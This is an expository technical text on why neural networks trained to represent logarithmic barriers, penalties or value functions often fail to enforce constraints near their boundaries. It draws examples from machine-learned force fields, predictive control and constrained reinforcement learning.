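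*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proved that an idealised, infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network becomes linear along every direction away from the origin. In the paper's experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line fitted the predictions outside the training range with a coefficient of determination (R²) always above 0.99. However, the theorem applies only far from the data, which excludes a strip of width 0.01 next to the wall. Hanin's result is more relevant to such a strip, although it covers only a single input.

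Other units do not solve the problem. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that tanh networks tend towards a constant outside the data, so they lose the slope altogether. Networks using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, are harder to predict. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a GELU network whose output diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit is flat on one side and linear on the other.

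Even a network that extrapolated the barrier's curvature as well as its slope would fail in the example. At a gap of 0.01 the curvature μ/s² is 100, so the slope would grow from 1 there to only 2 at the wall, and it would not balance a pull of 5 until 0.03 beyond the wall.

In materials simulation, for example, the energy of two atoms goes to infinity as the distance between them goes to zero, and this repulsion keeps them apart. Machine-learned force fields, which predict energies and forces much faster than quantum-mechanical calculations, have to reproduce it. In *Improving robustness and training efficiency of machine-learned potentials*, Yan, Fan and Zhu (2025) trained one for a lithium-containing battery material, using labels from an older, well-tested force field. After 13 rounds of collecting new data where the model needed them, they had 802 training structures and an energy error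 of 0.22 meV per atom, compared with 0.74 meV for the older force field on its own training data.

The new model nevertheless failed at short distances. When Yan and colleagues moved two lithium atoms towards each other, the energy rose as it should until they were 1.32 ångströms apart, then dropped, turning repulsion into attraction. This was worse than continuing the barrier in a straight line, which would have kept the force repulsive. The energy also had two false minima, at about 0.15 and 0.7 ångströms, and in simulations above 900 K, lithium ions clustered at almost exactly these distances. On cooling, the material changed its crystal structure at about 740 K instead of 880 K. The older model had the same defect, but only below 1.15 ångströms, and its simulations showed no such clusters.

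### Average error and the error at the wall

Training minimises an average error, usually the mean squared error, which can be small even if the error is large in a small region. The error there can be larger if it can change faster between nearby inputs.

Suppose the input is a single number between 0 and 1, the wall is at 1, and the error has Lipschitz constant 100. The worst case is a spike at the wall that rises in a straight line from zero to a height H. Its width is H/100, and the integral of its square is H³/300. If the root-mean-square error is 0.01, this integral equals 0.0001, so H³ = 0.03 and H is about 0.31. The error at the wall can therefore be 31 times the root-mean-square error, in a spike only 0.003 wide. A test on 100 random points would miss the spike about 73 per cent of the time. To reduce the worst-case error to 0.01, the root-mean-square error would have to shrink by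 a factor of about 170.

With more inputs the worst case grows, because a narrow spike takes up a smaller share of the volume. The same calculation for a cone-shaped spike on one face of a unit cube, with the same Lipschitz constant and the same average error, gives these figures:

| Number of inputs | Largest possible error at the wall | Share of the volume affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.3% |
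| 2 | 1.4 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 0.008% |
| 5 | 9.7 | 0.002% |
| 10 | 30 | 0.0007% |

These are worst cases, and a trained network's errors may be much smaller, but large local errors occur in practice. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (2022), Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender trained a network on 1,000 uniformly distributed random samples of a wavy function of one variable. The largest error was 0.19, almost 70 times the average absolute error of 0.0028.

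They also proved that more data cannot fix this in general. Suppose an algorithm has to recover any ReLU network of a given size from its values at sample points, to within a fixed error everywhere. The number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, even if it chooses each sample point based on the earlier ones. With 15 inputs, seven layers, weights bounded by 2 and a permitted error of about 0.001, that number exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. If only the average squared error has to be small, the number of samples grows only polynomially.

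The theorem assumes that nothing is known about the target except that some network of that size computes it. A designer who learns a barrier usually knows more, for instance that it increases towards the wall, and Berner and colleagues point out that an algorithm that uses such knowledge may do better. Learning the target is also much easier when it has a single input. Hanin showed that a minimal-weight network through m evenly spaced points on an interval of length 1 differs from the target by at most 2L/m everywhere on the interval, where L is the target's Lipschitz constant. For the barrier with μ = 0.01 down to a gap of 0.01, L is 1, so 1,000 points guarantee an error of at most 0.002. With three inputs, the same spacing would take a billion points.

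### Accurate values, wrong slopes

Even if the largest error is also small, the slope can be badly wrong. If the error is 0.001·sin(1000x), the values are never off by more than 0.001, but the slope is off by up to 1. In the wall problem with g = 1, this ripple creates a local minimum about every 0.006 units. An optimiser that starts in the middle of the feasible region can stop at the first one it reaches, far from the wall.

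Accurate values guarantee accurate slopes only if the curvature of the error is limited too. By Landau's inequality, if the error is at most ε in size and its curvature at most M in size over a long enough interval, its slope is at most 2√(εM) in size. If the network's curvature differs from the barrier's by no more than the barrier's own curvature at gap s, μ/s², the slope error at that gap is at most 2√(εμ)/s. Relative to the true slope, μ/s, that is at most 2√(ε/μ). To guarantee the slope to within 10 per cent, the values have to be accurate to μ/400, or 0.000025 for μ = 0.01. A ReLU network does not meet the curvature condition, because its slope jumps wherever two linear pieces meet.

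### Newton's method with a learned Hessian

When a barrier is computed from an exact formula, its ill-conditioned Hessian does little harm. The large errors are perpendicular to the boundary, and Newton's method divides them by the curvature in that direction, which is equally large. There is no reason to expect a trained network's errors to point the same way.

This calculation uses the two-variable example from the previous section and is not a measurement on a trained network. With μ = 0.001, the true Hessian at the minimiser is diag(1000, 1), so the curvature is 1000 across the wall and 1 along it. If the learned Hessian has an error of 1 per cent of the matrix norm, that error has size 10 and can point in any direction.

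- If it adds 10 to the curvature along the wall, the curvature there is 11 instead of 1, and each Newton step covers only a eleventh of the distance it should.
- If it subtracts 10, the curvature is −9. The Newton step then points away from the minimum.
- If it appears in the two off-diagonal entries, the matrix mixes the directions. From a point at the right gap, 0.001, but 0.1 away from the solution along the wall, the Newton step also moves 0.0011 towards the wall and so lands outside.

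A learned barrier weakens the safeguards that practical algorithms have against bad steps. The true logarithm is undefined outside the feasible region, so an algorithm that steps outside gets an invalid value and shortens the step. A network returns an ordinary number there, and the algorithm accepts the step if that number is lower than the current value.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero wherever it exists. The relative error in the Hessian is therefore 100 per cent, and the learned barrier contributes no curvature to Newton's method. Methods that use second derivatives need a network with smooth activation functions.

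One way to prevent the damage is to keep the learned curvature along every line within 1 per cent of the true curvature along that line. The Newton step is then also accurate to about 1 per cent, with lengths weighted by the Hessian. In the example, the curvature along the wall would have to be correct to within 0.01 rather than 10. Ordinary training does not aim for this, because an error of 10 is small relative to an entry of 1000.

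A second way is to learn only the constraint function c and apply the logarithm by formula. For any c, the large part of the Hessian is then (μ/c²)∇c∇cᵀ, which never has negative curvature. An error of 0.01 in the second derivatives of c is multiplied by μ/c, which is about 1 here, so it changes the curvature along the wall by only 0.01. If the learned gradient of c is tilted by 0.01 radians, about half a degree, off-diagonal entries of 10 still appear, but they are consistent with a slightly tilted wall. Newton's method moves along that wall and no longer breaks down, though the solution is still wrong to the extent that the learned wall is misplaced.

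### Keeping the logarithm outside the network

If the constraint is known, the simplest remedy is to keep the barrier as a formula and train the network only on the rest of the objective. In the wall problem, the total is −g·x − μ ln(1 − x) + r(x), where r is the error of the learned part. If the slope of r is never larger than R, the minimiser keeps a gap of at least μ/(g + R) from the wall. With μ = 0.01, g = 5 and R = 1, the gap is at least 0.0017, compared with 0.002 when there is no error. A larger R allows the minimiser to get closer to the wall, but the gap stays positive for any finite R.

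Yan and colleagues repaired their force field by adding the Ziegler–Biersack–Littmark (ZBL) potential, a standard formula for the repulsion between atomic nuclei. It acts in full below 0.9 ångströms and fades out by 1.8 ångströms, where the learned part takes over. With it, 25 training structures were enough for reliable results, and the number of data-collection rounds fell from 13 to 3. The exact form of the repulsion mattered little, since it only had to keep the atoms apart.

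Other recent force fields take a similar approach. For a family of heat-resistant alloys, *Nine-element machine-learned interatomic potentials for multiphase refractory alloys* (2026) subtracts the repulsive formula from the quantum-mechanical energies before training, so that the model fits only the difference. The resulting potentials stay smooth as the distance goes to zero. *ILMlip* (November 2026), a general-purpose force field, still adds the ZBL term by formula. *Repulsive interatomic potentials calculated at three levels of theory* (2025) notes that this approach works only if the learned part does not take extreme values at short distances, where it has no data.

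In *Safety-Critical Koopman-MPC-Initialized Practical Fixed-Time Integral Reinforcement Learning*, Vu (2026) estimates a value function as the sum of a fixed barrier term and a weighted sum of smooth basis functions, and learning adjusts only the weights. For a constraint h(x) ≥ 0, the barrier term contains the square of ln(1 + 1/(γh)), where γ > 0 is a constant, shifted so that it is zero at the target state. The controller uses the slope of the estimate, and near the boundary most of this slope comes from the barrier term.

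The safety argument is that the value would have to become infinite for the state to reach the boundary. Two of its assumptions are that the basis functions can uniformly approximate the rest of the value function and its slopes, and that the limited inputs are strong enough at every state to reduce the value at a prescribed rate.

The second assumption excludes some ordinary systems. For the car that brakes before a wall, suppose the barrier depends only on the distance d to the wall. As the car approaches at speed v, the barrier term rises at a rate that goes to infinity, while braking acts only on the speed and lowers the value at a finite rate. The true value function is infinite at every state from which the car can no longer stop in time, but the barrier term is still finite there. The network would therefore have to learn the missing infinite part, and the Lipschitz limit applies to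 it again. Keeping the barrier as a formula helps only if the formula goes to infinity at the same states as the true value function.

An intermediate option is to give the network −ln c(x) as an additional input. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate well if the right non-linearity is built into their structure or inputs, because the network then has to learn only a linear relation. They proved that a wide ReLU network extrapolates linear functions correctly if the training data surround the origin in all directions. In the wall problem, a network that multiplied the logarithm by 0.009 instead of 0.01 would place the minimiser at 90 per cent of the correct gap, where it would still satisfy the constraint. With the logarithm as an input, the Lipschitz limit applies to changes in the logarithm rather than changes in x.

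### Training on slopes and sampling near the wall

If the slope matters, a network can also learn it directly, which avoids having to differentiate a network trained only on values. *Robust Learning-Based Predictive Control for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) does this for a predictive controller with logarithmic barriers in its cost. The network outputs the costate, which is the gradient of the value function. The training target for each state is the sum of three terms: the barrier's slope, taken from its formula; the slope of the ordinary cost; and the network's own prediction for the next state, carried back through a linear model of the system.

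However, the Lipschitz limit is stricter for a network that learns slopes. The slope μ/s changes at the rate μ/s², so a network with Lipschitz constant L can follow it only down to a gap of √(μ/L). To reach the gap of 0.002 in the wall example with g = 5, a network that learns values needs L = 5, while one that learns slopes needs L = 2500.

Zhang and colleagues avoid such steep functions by relaxing the barrier, replacing the logarithm with a function of limited curvature once the gap is smaller than a chosen κ. For a single constraint, the slope at the wall is at most 2μ/κ, so the relaxed barrier is only a finite penalty near the wall. Countering a pull of 5 with μ = 0.01 would need κ below 0.004. The safety proof also relies on a check by the controller, which uses a newly learned plan only if the predicted states satisfy tightened constraints and the value decreases, and otherwise continues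 with the previous plan.

Few extra training points are needed near the wall when there is only one input and the position of the wall is known. If each point is 10 per cent farther from the wall than the next, straight lines between the points match the barrier's slope to within 5 per cent. Covering distances from 0.1 down to 0.0001 takes about 73 points. Evenly spaced points would need to number 10,000 to give the same accuracy at the smallest distance. The data only have to reach somewhat closer to the wall than μ/g, where g is the strongest pull.

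With more inputs, the wall is a surface, and the data have to cover all of it. Ten inputs give a surface with nine directions, and sampling 73 gaps at each position, with only ten positions along each direction, takes 73 billion points. A designer can reduce this number by sampling only the parts of the wall that the system approaches, but those can be hard to find. Yan and colleagues used 13 rounds to try to collect data where the model lacked them, and still missed the close pairs of atoms, which are too rare in short simulations. One nanosecond of the large simulation covers about as many states as 64 nanoseconds of a single crystal cell, but storing those 64 nanoseconds would produce about 6.4 million snapshots to search.

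### Learning the minimiser instead of the barrier

A controller does not need the barrier itself, only the input that minimises the total cost. This minimiser changes much more gently than the barrier does. Suppose a controller would like to apply the input x but must stay below 1, and therefore chooses u to minimise

(u − x)²/2 − μ ln(1 − u).

Without the barrier, the best permitted input u equals x until x reaches the limit of 1, then stays at 1, so the curve has a kink at x = 1. With the barrier, the curve is smooth. Its slope is s²/(s² + μ), where s = 1 − u is the gap to the limit, and this lies between 0 and 1 for every μ. A network that imitates this function therefore never needs a slope above 1, even though the barrier goes to infinity.

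A smaller μ brings the smoothed input closer to the exact one but increases its maximum curvature. At x = 1, the smoothed input is √μ below the exact one, and its curvature reaches its maximum of 1/(4√μ). Lowering μ from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.01 but raises the curvature from 2.5 to 25.

In *On the Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Smoothed Model Predictive Control*, Pfrommer, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2023) developed this approach for predictive control of linear systems with linear constraints. The exact control law for such a system consists of linear pieces whose number can grow exponentially with the prediction horizon. One simple system with two state variables has 261 pieces. Replacing the constraints with logarithmic barriers smooths the law and changes the planned inputs by at most a constant times √μ.

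In a follow-up, *Improved Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Barrier Model Predictive Control*, Pfrommer, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2024) showed that the slope of the smoothed law at any state is a weighted average of slopes from the original problem, one for each suitable combination of active constraints. The barrier parameter μ affects only the weights, so the Lipschitz constant does not depend on it. The curvature grows as μ falls, which is unavoidable because any smooth function that stays within ε of a kinked one must have a curvature of order 1/ε somewhere. Along one direction, the barrier achieves the best possible trade-off between closeness and curvature.

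Their guarantee for a learned controller again requires accurate slopes. Along trajectories of the original controller, the network has to match both the controller's outputs and their derivatives with respect to the state, with errors inversely proportional to the number N of training trajectories. If the original controller is also stable enough, the state under the learned controller stays within 8γε₀/N of the state under the original with high probability, where ε₀/N is the output error and γ measures how strongly the system amplifies disturbances. The theorem requires more trajectories as μ gets smaller.

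Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method on the system with 261 pieces, training networks with smooth units on 20 or 50 trajectories of 20 steps each. For comparison, they also smoothed the exact control law by averaging it over random changes in the state. At every level of smoothness, the networks imitated the barrier-based controller more closely than the averaged control law. Averaging flattens the control law, and with strong smoothing it can no longer stabilise the system. The barrier-based controller still stabilised the system even with strong smoothing, and it was easier to imitate when μ was larger.

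The guarantee limits only the distance between the two trajectories, so it does not by itself ensure that the learned controller satisfies the constraints. If the original controller stays more than 8γε₀/N from a constraint boundary, the learned one stays inside as well. The barrier ensures a minimum gap, but this gap shrinks in proportion to √μ or μ, depending on how strongly the cost pulls towards the constraint. Reducing μ to get closer to the exact optimum therefore requires a more accurate network, because the control law bends more sharply and the smaller gap leaves less room for the network's errors.

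## Constraints folded into a learned cost, reward or value function

A constraint that exists only as a term of a learned objective is a penalty, even if the designer modelled it on a barrier, because a neural network's output is finite. Whether the constraint holds depends on the shape of the penalty, the pull towards the boundary and the network's errors.

### Three finite penalties at the wall

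In the wall problem, the objective −g·x pulls x to the right and the constraint is x ≤ 1. Let v = max(0, x − 1) be the violation and ρ the penalty weight.

A quadratic penalty adds (ρ/2)v² to the cost, where v is the distance past the constraint boundary. If the original cost falls at rate g in that direction, the total has slope −g + ρv, so the minimiser violates the constraint by g/ρ. For g = 1, the violation is 0.1 with ρ = 10 and 0.001 with ρ = 1000. It never reaches zero for finite ρ, because the penalty has zero slope at the boundary and can't offset even a small g there.

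A linear penalty adds ρv, which has its full slope ρ immediately beyond the wall. If ρ is larger than g, the minimiser is exactly x = 1. If ρ is smaller than g, the total keeps falling beyond the wall and has no minimiser.

A capped barrier follows −μ ln(1 − x) until it reaches a value M, then stays at M, including outside the feasible region. With μ = 0.01, M = 0.1 and g = 1, an optimiser that takes small steps from the inside still stops at the correct gap of 0.01 from the boundary. But outside the boundary the total falls at the rate g again, and more than 0.044 past the boundary it is lower than at the correct gap. If one long step lands there, the optimiser accepts it, and the slope does not lead it back to the feasible region.

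| Added term | Result for g = 1 | Result for g = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic penalty, ρ = 2 | Violation of 0.5 | Violation of 2.5 |
| Linear penalty, ρ = 2 | Exactly at the wall | No minimum |
| Barrier with μ = 0.01, capped at 0.1 | Local minimum at gap 0.01; lower total from 0.044 beyond the wall | Local minimum at gap 0.002; lower total from 0.006 beyond the wall |

When the objective's pull toward violating the constraint is stronger than the designer expected, a quadratic penalty gets gradually worse, while a linear one fails all at once. The textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* shows that a quadratic penalty can also fail completely, using the example of minimising −5x₁² + x₂² subject to x₁ = 1. For any penalty weight below 10, the objective falls faster than the penalty rises, so the sum has no minimum.

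### What an exact penalty needs to know

A penalty is exact if some finite weight makes the solution of the constrained problem a minimiser of the penalised one. The linear penalty at the wall is exact for ρ > g, where g is also the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint. More generally, if the penalty is ρ times the sum of all violations, a strict local solution that satisfies the usual first-order conditions is a local minimiser of the penalised problem for every ρ above the largest multiplier. One of the chapter's examples minimises x₁ + x₂ on the circle x₁² + x₂² = 2, where the multiplier has size 0.5. Any linear penalty with a weight above 0.5 gives the correct answer, (−1, −1), while a quadratic penalty of weight 1 gives about (−1.1, −1.1).

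An exact penalty needs a kink at the boundary. A smooth penalty that is zero on the boundary and never negative has zero slope there. For the sum of the objective and the penalty to have its minimum there, the objective's slope would also have to be zero, which it generally is not at the solution of a constrained problem. A network with smooth units such as tanh therefore cannot represent an exact penalty. A ReLU network can have a kink, but its position depends on training. If the kink is off the boundary by ε, the minimiser is too.

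The designer also has to choose ρ before knowing the multipliers, which are part of the solution. There are several ways around this:

- **Raising the weight.** An algorithm can multiply ρ by 5 or 10 until the minimiser is feasible. If the first weight is far too small, this takes many rounds, and a very large weight makes the function hard to minimise. In predictive control, *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* warns that a linear term that is too small may lose exactness, while a large one can do harm of its own.
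- **Estimating the multipliers.** Estimates taken far from the solution can be wrong. With an augmented Lagrangian method, the violation shrinks from about λ/ρ to the error in the estimate divided by ρ. In the circle example, an estimate of 0.4 instead of 0.5 moves the result from about (−1.1, −1.1) to about (−1.02, −1.02).
- **Bounding the multipliers.** In a convex problem, one strictly feasible point is enough. If its cost is at most 10 above the optimum and it satisfies every constraint with at least 0.1 to spare, the multipliers add up to at most 10/0.1 = 100.

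Exact penalty methods fell out of favour during the 1990s because their weights were hard to choose. Newer update rules have since largely overcome this problem by adjusting the penalty weight ρ while the optimiser runs. However, a network trained on penalised values has ρ built into its outputs, so changing ρ usually requires new labels and retraining.

### How an optimiser finds the weak spots

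Suppose a network has learned the linear penalty at the wall with a uniform error of at most ε. At distance d beyond the wall, the true total is higher than at the wall by (ρ − g)d. The network can underestimate the penalty there by ε and overestimate it at the wall by ε, so the learned total may be lower beyond the wall as long as

d ≤ 2ε/(ρ − g).

With ρ = 2, g = 1 and ε = 0.01, the minimiser can lie up to 0.02 outside the feasible set. This can happen even if the learned penalty is too low in only one place, because minimisation selects the point where the sum of cost and penalty is lowest.

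This selection also makes test errors misleading. If a planner compares 1,000 candidate inputs of equal true cost, and the network's errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 0.01, the winning candidate's estimated cost is too low by about 0.032 on average, more than three times the typical error. With a million candidates, the average underestimate is about 0.049. A real network's errors are not independent, but the bias has the same direction because the optimiser tends to select inputs whose cost the network underestimates.

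A larger weight reduces the possible violation if ε stays the same. It may not, since a steeper function is harder to fit. If the error grows in proportion to ρ, the violation approaches a fixed value instead of zero. A margin helps more directly. If the designer makes the penalty start at 1 − η instead of 1, the minimiser satisfies the true constraint whenever

η(ρ − g) ≥ 2ε.

A weak penalty can fail to enforce a constraint even without any learning error. Chatzikiriakos and colleagues give an example with two state variables, governed by ẋ₁ = u and ẋ₂ = −x₂ + 2u, both of which must stay between −1 and 1. The controller should bring the system to zero from x₁ = −1, x₂ = 1. Moving x₁ towards zero requires a positive input u, but any u above 0.5 pushes x₂ over its limit. Ordinary predictive control, with the limits as hard constraints, keeps x₂ within its limits. With a linear penalty of weight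 5 and no margin, the controller breaks the limit even though it uses the exact value function, because reaching zero faster improves the objective by more than the penalty worsens it.

### A value function with a guarantee

Chatzikiriakos and colleagues prove a theorem about a complete controller that uses the margin. They scale each limit to 1 and tighten it to 1 − η. Their value function V(x) includes a penalty of ρ times each amount by which the planned states exceed the tightened limits. At every time step, the controller picks the input that minimises the cost of the current step plus Ṽ, the network's approximation of V, at the next state.

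Call a state a valid start if some plan from it respects all the tightened limits. Let V_max be an upper bound on V over the valid starts, and ε a uniform bound on the difference between Ṽ and V. The true constraints then hold along every trajectory from a valid start if

ηρ ≥ V_max + 4ε.

The proof treats the value function as a fence:

1. A state outside the true limits exceeds a tightened limit by more than η, so its value V is above ηρ.
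2. If Ṽ is at most V_max + 3ε at some state, then V is at most V_max + 4ε, hence at most ηρ. The state therefore lies inside the true limits.
3. At a valid start, Ṽ is at most V_max + ε. With exact values, V would fall at each step by at least the cost of that step. The network's errors can turn this fall into a rise of at most 2ε, so the next state still has Ṽ ≤ V_max + 3ε and lies inside.
4. If the next state is no longer a valid start, a further assumption makes the step cost there larger than 2ε. Ṽ then falls at every step until the state is a valid start again.

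The designer does not have to know any multiplier. V_max takes its place, and an upper bound on a total cost is much easier to find, though it usually demands a larger weight. The theorem also needs the following:

- The controller's model of the dynamics is exact.
- Near the target, a known control law keeps the state in a terminal set and lowers the cost, and this also works for every shrunken copy of the set.
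- The learned controller never leaves the region where the soft-constrained problem has a solution. This is automatic if no admissible input can take the system from inside the limits to outside that region in one step.
- The step cost exceeds 2ε at every state that is within the true limits but is not a valid start.

Chatzikiriakos and colleagues tested the design on a simulated mass on a nonlinear spring, with two state variables and a horizon of 50 steps. They chose η = 0.3 and ρ = 1000, and conservatively estimated V_max at 154. The inequality then becomes 300 ≥ 154 + 4ε, which allows an error of up to 36.5. The assumption on the step cost is far stricter. Outside the tightened limits the step cost is at least 0.7² = 0.49, so ε must stay below about 0.25. After training on 729 points, the measured error was 0.0011. In the simulations shown, the learned controller behaved much like the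 original and kept the state within the set of valid starts. It compared 100 inputs in one millisecond on an ordinary notebook computer.

The validation error was measured on 1,000 random samples, but the theorem needs a bound at every state. Even if none of the 1,000 errors exceeded 0.25, the error could still exceed 0.25 on up to 0.3 per cent of the state space, at 95 per cent confidence. In this example, that is the area of a square with sides of about 0.11, in a state space with sides of 2.

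Such a patch is most likely at the tightened limits. Beyond them, the value rises by at least 1000 per unit of violation, so a network that started the penalty 0.00025 too late would be wrong by 0.25. The training points formed a grid with a spacing of about 0.08. If a kink lay midway between two neighboring grid points, a straight line joining them would be off by about 19.

To avoid fitting this kink, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues split the value function between two networks. A performance network learns the ordinary cost, which is smooth. A safety network learns the penalty part and outputs max(0, V̂), where V̂ is the quantity it fits. Wherever the constraints hold, the penalty is zero and V̂ can take any negative value, so V̂ can pass smoothly through zero while taking the maximum produces the kink. Training still determines where V̂ crosses zero, so the split makes the required accuracy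 easier to reach but does not prove that the networks reach it. For that proof, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues point to existing procedures that alternate between verifying and refining a network.

With a margin of η = 0.3, the controller plans to use only 70 per cent of the permitted range. Reducing η to 0.03 would require a weight above 5,000 and make the value function more than five times as steep outside the limits.

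### Barriers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm improves a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state, usually a network) by trying it out and adjusting it to collect more reward. A standard way to add safety is to assign a cost to undesirable events and require the expected total cost to stay below a limit. This is weaker than constraining every state, because a policy whose average total cost is below the limit can still exceed it in some episodes.

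*IPO* (2019) adds a logarithmic barrier on the remaining budget to the objective of proximal policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update changes the policy. The barrier has an exact form, but the remaining budget is estimated. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) aims to keep the policy safe throughout training by approaching the optimum from inside the constraint boundary. It gives the barrier's contribution to the gradient as μ∇V/V for each constraint, where V is the amount by which the current policy satisfies that constraint. Close to the boundary, V is small, so an error in its estimate changes the whole update.

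If the measured cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 1, estimating V to within 10 per cent takes about 10,000 episodes when V = 0.1 and a million when V = 0.01. With fewer episodes, the estimate may be negative, and the logarithm is then undefined. At the barrier's optimum, V equals μ divided by the multiplier, so each tenfold reduction in μ requires a hundred times as many episodes to keep the same relative accuracy.

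Some constraints also have kinks, for example where the most restrictive of several limits changes. *Safe non-smooth black-box optimization with application to policy search* (2019) smooths the objective and the largest constraint value before taking the logarithm. Since the barrier's gradient has no single Lipschitz constant, the method uses a local one that holds in a ball around the current point. It converges to a point that approximately satisfies the optimality conditions of the smoothed problem rather than the original one.

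Penalties that act only after a violation avoid the infinite gradient, but they again require choosing a weight. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) note in *CSPO* that a badly tuned penalty leads to either overly cautious policies or persistent violations. Methods that adjust a multiplier during training respond late and tend to oscillate. Their method keeps the multiplier and adds a squared penalty, divided by the squared slope of the constraint. For a wall at x = 1, writing the constraint as 10(x − 1) ≤ 0 instead of x − 1 ≤ 0 would make an ordinary squared penalty a hundred times as steep. With the division, the correction is the same fraction of the distance back to the wall in both cases.

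The extra term and its slope are zero wherever the constraint holds, so the problem keeps its original solutions. On navigation and locomotion benchmarks, the method returned to safety faster than earlier penalty and multiplier methods, but its correction acts only after it has left the feasible region.

Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, wanted a penalty that acts before the limit and stays finite there. They trained a walking policy for a humanoid robot with limits on how fast its joints may move, accelerate and change their commands. The penalty starts at 70 per cent of a limit. If u runs from 0 at that point to 1 at the limit, it is proportional to

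1 − (1 − u)^κ, with κ = 2.

The result sets the probability that the training episode ends at that step, in which case the policy loses all its future reward. At the limit this probability is 25 or 50 per cent, depending on the part of the body, and it rises further with the size of the violation.

For κ > 1 the penalty is steepest where it starts, and its slope falls to zero at the limit, unlike a logarithmic barrier, which steepens toward the limit. In a simplified version at the wall, the penalty starts at x = 0.7 and reaches 0.5 at x = 1. With g = 1, it pushes any point between 0.7 and 0.91 back to 0.7. Above 0.91 the pull is stronger, and the point slides to the wall, where only the additional penalty for violations can stop it. With g = 2 the turning point moves to 0.82, and the total at the wall is now lower than at 0.7. The penalty therefore acts as a hill in front of the limit. It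 keeps a policy away as long as the hill is high enough, but provides no resistance at the limit itself.

Panchal and colleagues measured the percentage of time steps in which at least one joint exceeded a limit, over 1.28 million simulated steps per method. The table gives this percentage and the reward for following the commanded speed.

| Method | Upper-body acceleration | Upper-body command rate | Lower-body acceleration | Lower-body command rate | Tracking reward |
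|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reward penalty | 7.90 | 6.20 | 5.10 | 6.80 | 39.02 |
| Stronger reward penalties | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 36.02 |
| Logarithmic barrier | 0.89 | 0.15 | 3.22 | 1.22 | 32.02 |
| Termination after violations only | 0.31 | 1.43 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 34.17 |
| Bounded penalty, κ = 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 35.00 |
| Bounded penalty, κ = 3 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 34.95 |

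The policy with the weakest penalty earned the highest reward and broke the limits most often, as one would expect if a policy can trade violations for reward. The bounded penalty had the fewest violations, yet well-tuned reward penalties came close to the version with κ = 2. Part of the advantage also comes from setting separate limits for the upper and lower body. The method with terminations only was trained with the looser lower-body limits for the whole robot. Compared with stronger reward penalties, separate limits without the early penalty cut the average upper-body command rate from 1.72 to 0.83 radians per second, and adding the early penalty reduced it to 0.65.

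The results depend heavily on the settings. With κ = 3, the error in following the commanded speed rose from 0.30 to 0.35 metres per second. Starting the penalty at 50 per cent of the limit instead of 70 per cent made training collapse, with upper-body acceleration violations in 3.5 per cent of steps. The stated goal is to respect every limit at every step, but a violation rate of 0.10 per cent still amounts to about 1,280 steps.

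### Requirements that no fixed weighting can meet

A penalty with a large enough weight can enforce some requirements in reinforcement learning. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) considers the requirement that the total cost of an episode exceed a limit c with probability at most α. If G is the most reward that a policy could gain by exceeding the limit, a weight of at least G/(αc) suffices, because a policy that broke the requirement would lose all of that gain to the penalty. For G = 10, c = 25 and α = 1 per cent, the weight is 40. For α = 0.01 per cent it is 4,000, and it grows without bound as α goes to zero.

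For other requirements, no weight works. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a small monitoring problem. A robot moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region, and should otherwise spend as much time as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem, since the robot then spends a third of its time in each place.

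Now replace the two requirements with rewards. Each step at the base earns 1, and each step in the two regions earns w₁ and w₂. One can go through all the possible weights:

- If w₁ is larger than w₂, the best policy ignores the second region. The reverse holds if w₂ is larger.
- If both are equal and below 1, the best policy returns to the base at every second step. The regions together get half the time instead of two thirds.
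- If both are equal and above 1, the best policy stays in one region for good.
- If both equal 1, every policy earns the same. The correct one is among the optimal policies, but so is every wrong one.

The problem would remain even if a network learned these rewards perfectly. Adjusting the weights during training does not solve it, because the policy keeps switching between the extremes and is wrong at whatever point training stops. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep adjusting the weights during operation and give them to the policy as an extra input. When the robot has spent too little time in a region, that region's weight rises until the policy sends the robot there. They prove that the long-run averages then meet the requirements with probability one, at a reward close to the optimum. The proof assumes bounded rewards, unbiased estimates and the existence of a policy that meets every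 requirement with some slack.

The result concerns shares of time, whereas for a rule such as "never enter this region", a fixed weight can be enough. If a problem has finitely many states and actions and a safe policy exists, some finite penalty makes every unsafe policy worse than the safe one. The guarantee on long-run averages is of little use for such a rule because it permits any finite number of violations.

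### Enforcing the constraint outside the objective

The alternative is to let the network optimise performance and have a separate component enforce the constraint. *Safe and Efficient Model Predictive Control Using Neural Networks* (Tabas and Zhang, 2022) compares three networks that plan inputs for a linear system with three state variables, two inputs and bounded disturbances. The first is trained with a linear penalty on state violations and has no guarantee of satisfying the constraints. The second ends in a projection layer, which solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted plan closest to the network's output.

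The third uses a gauge map. Clipping each coordinate is enough to keep the network's raw output in a cube. The map then scales the output along its direction from the centre so that the surface of the cube lands on the surface of the permitted set. If the permitted inputs are the interval from 0 to 1 and the centre is 0.5, a raw output y between −1 and 1 becomes 0.5 + 0.5y. The plan therefore stays inside the set whatever the network's weights are. The method needs an interior point of the permitted set for each state, which Tabas and Zhang computed with a simple linear formula in their example.

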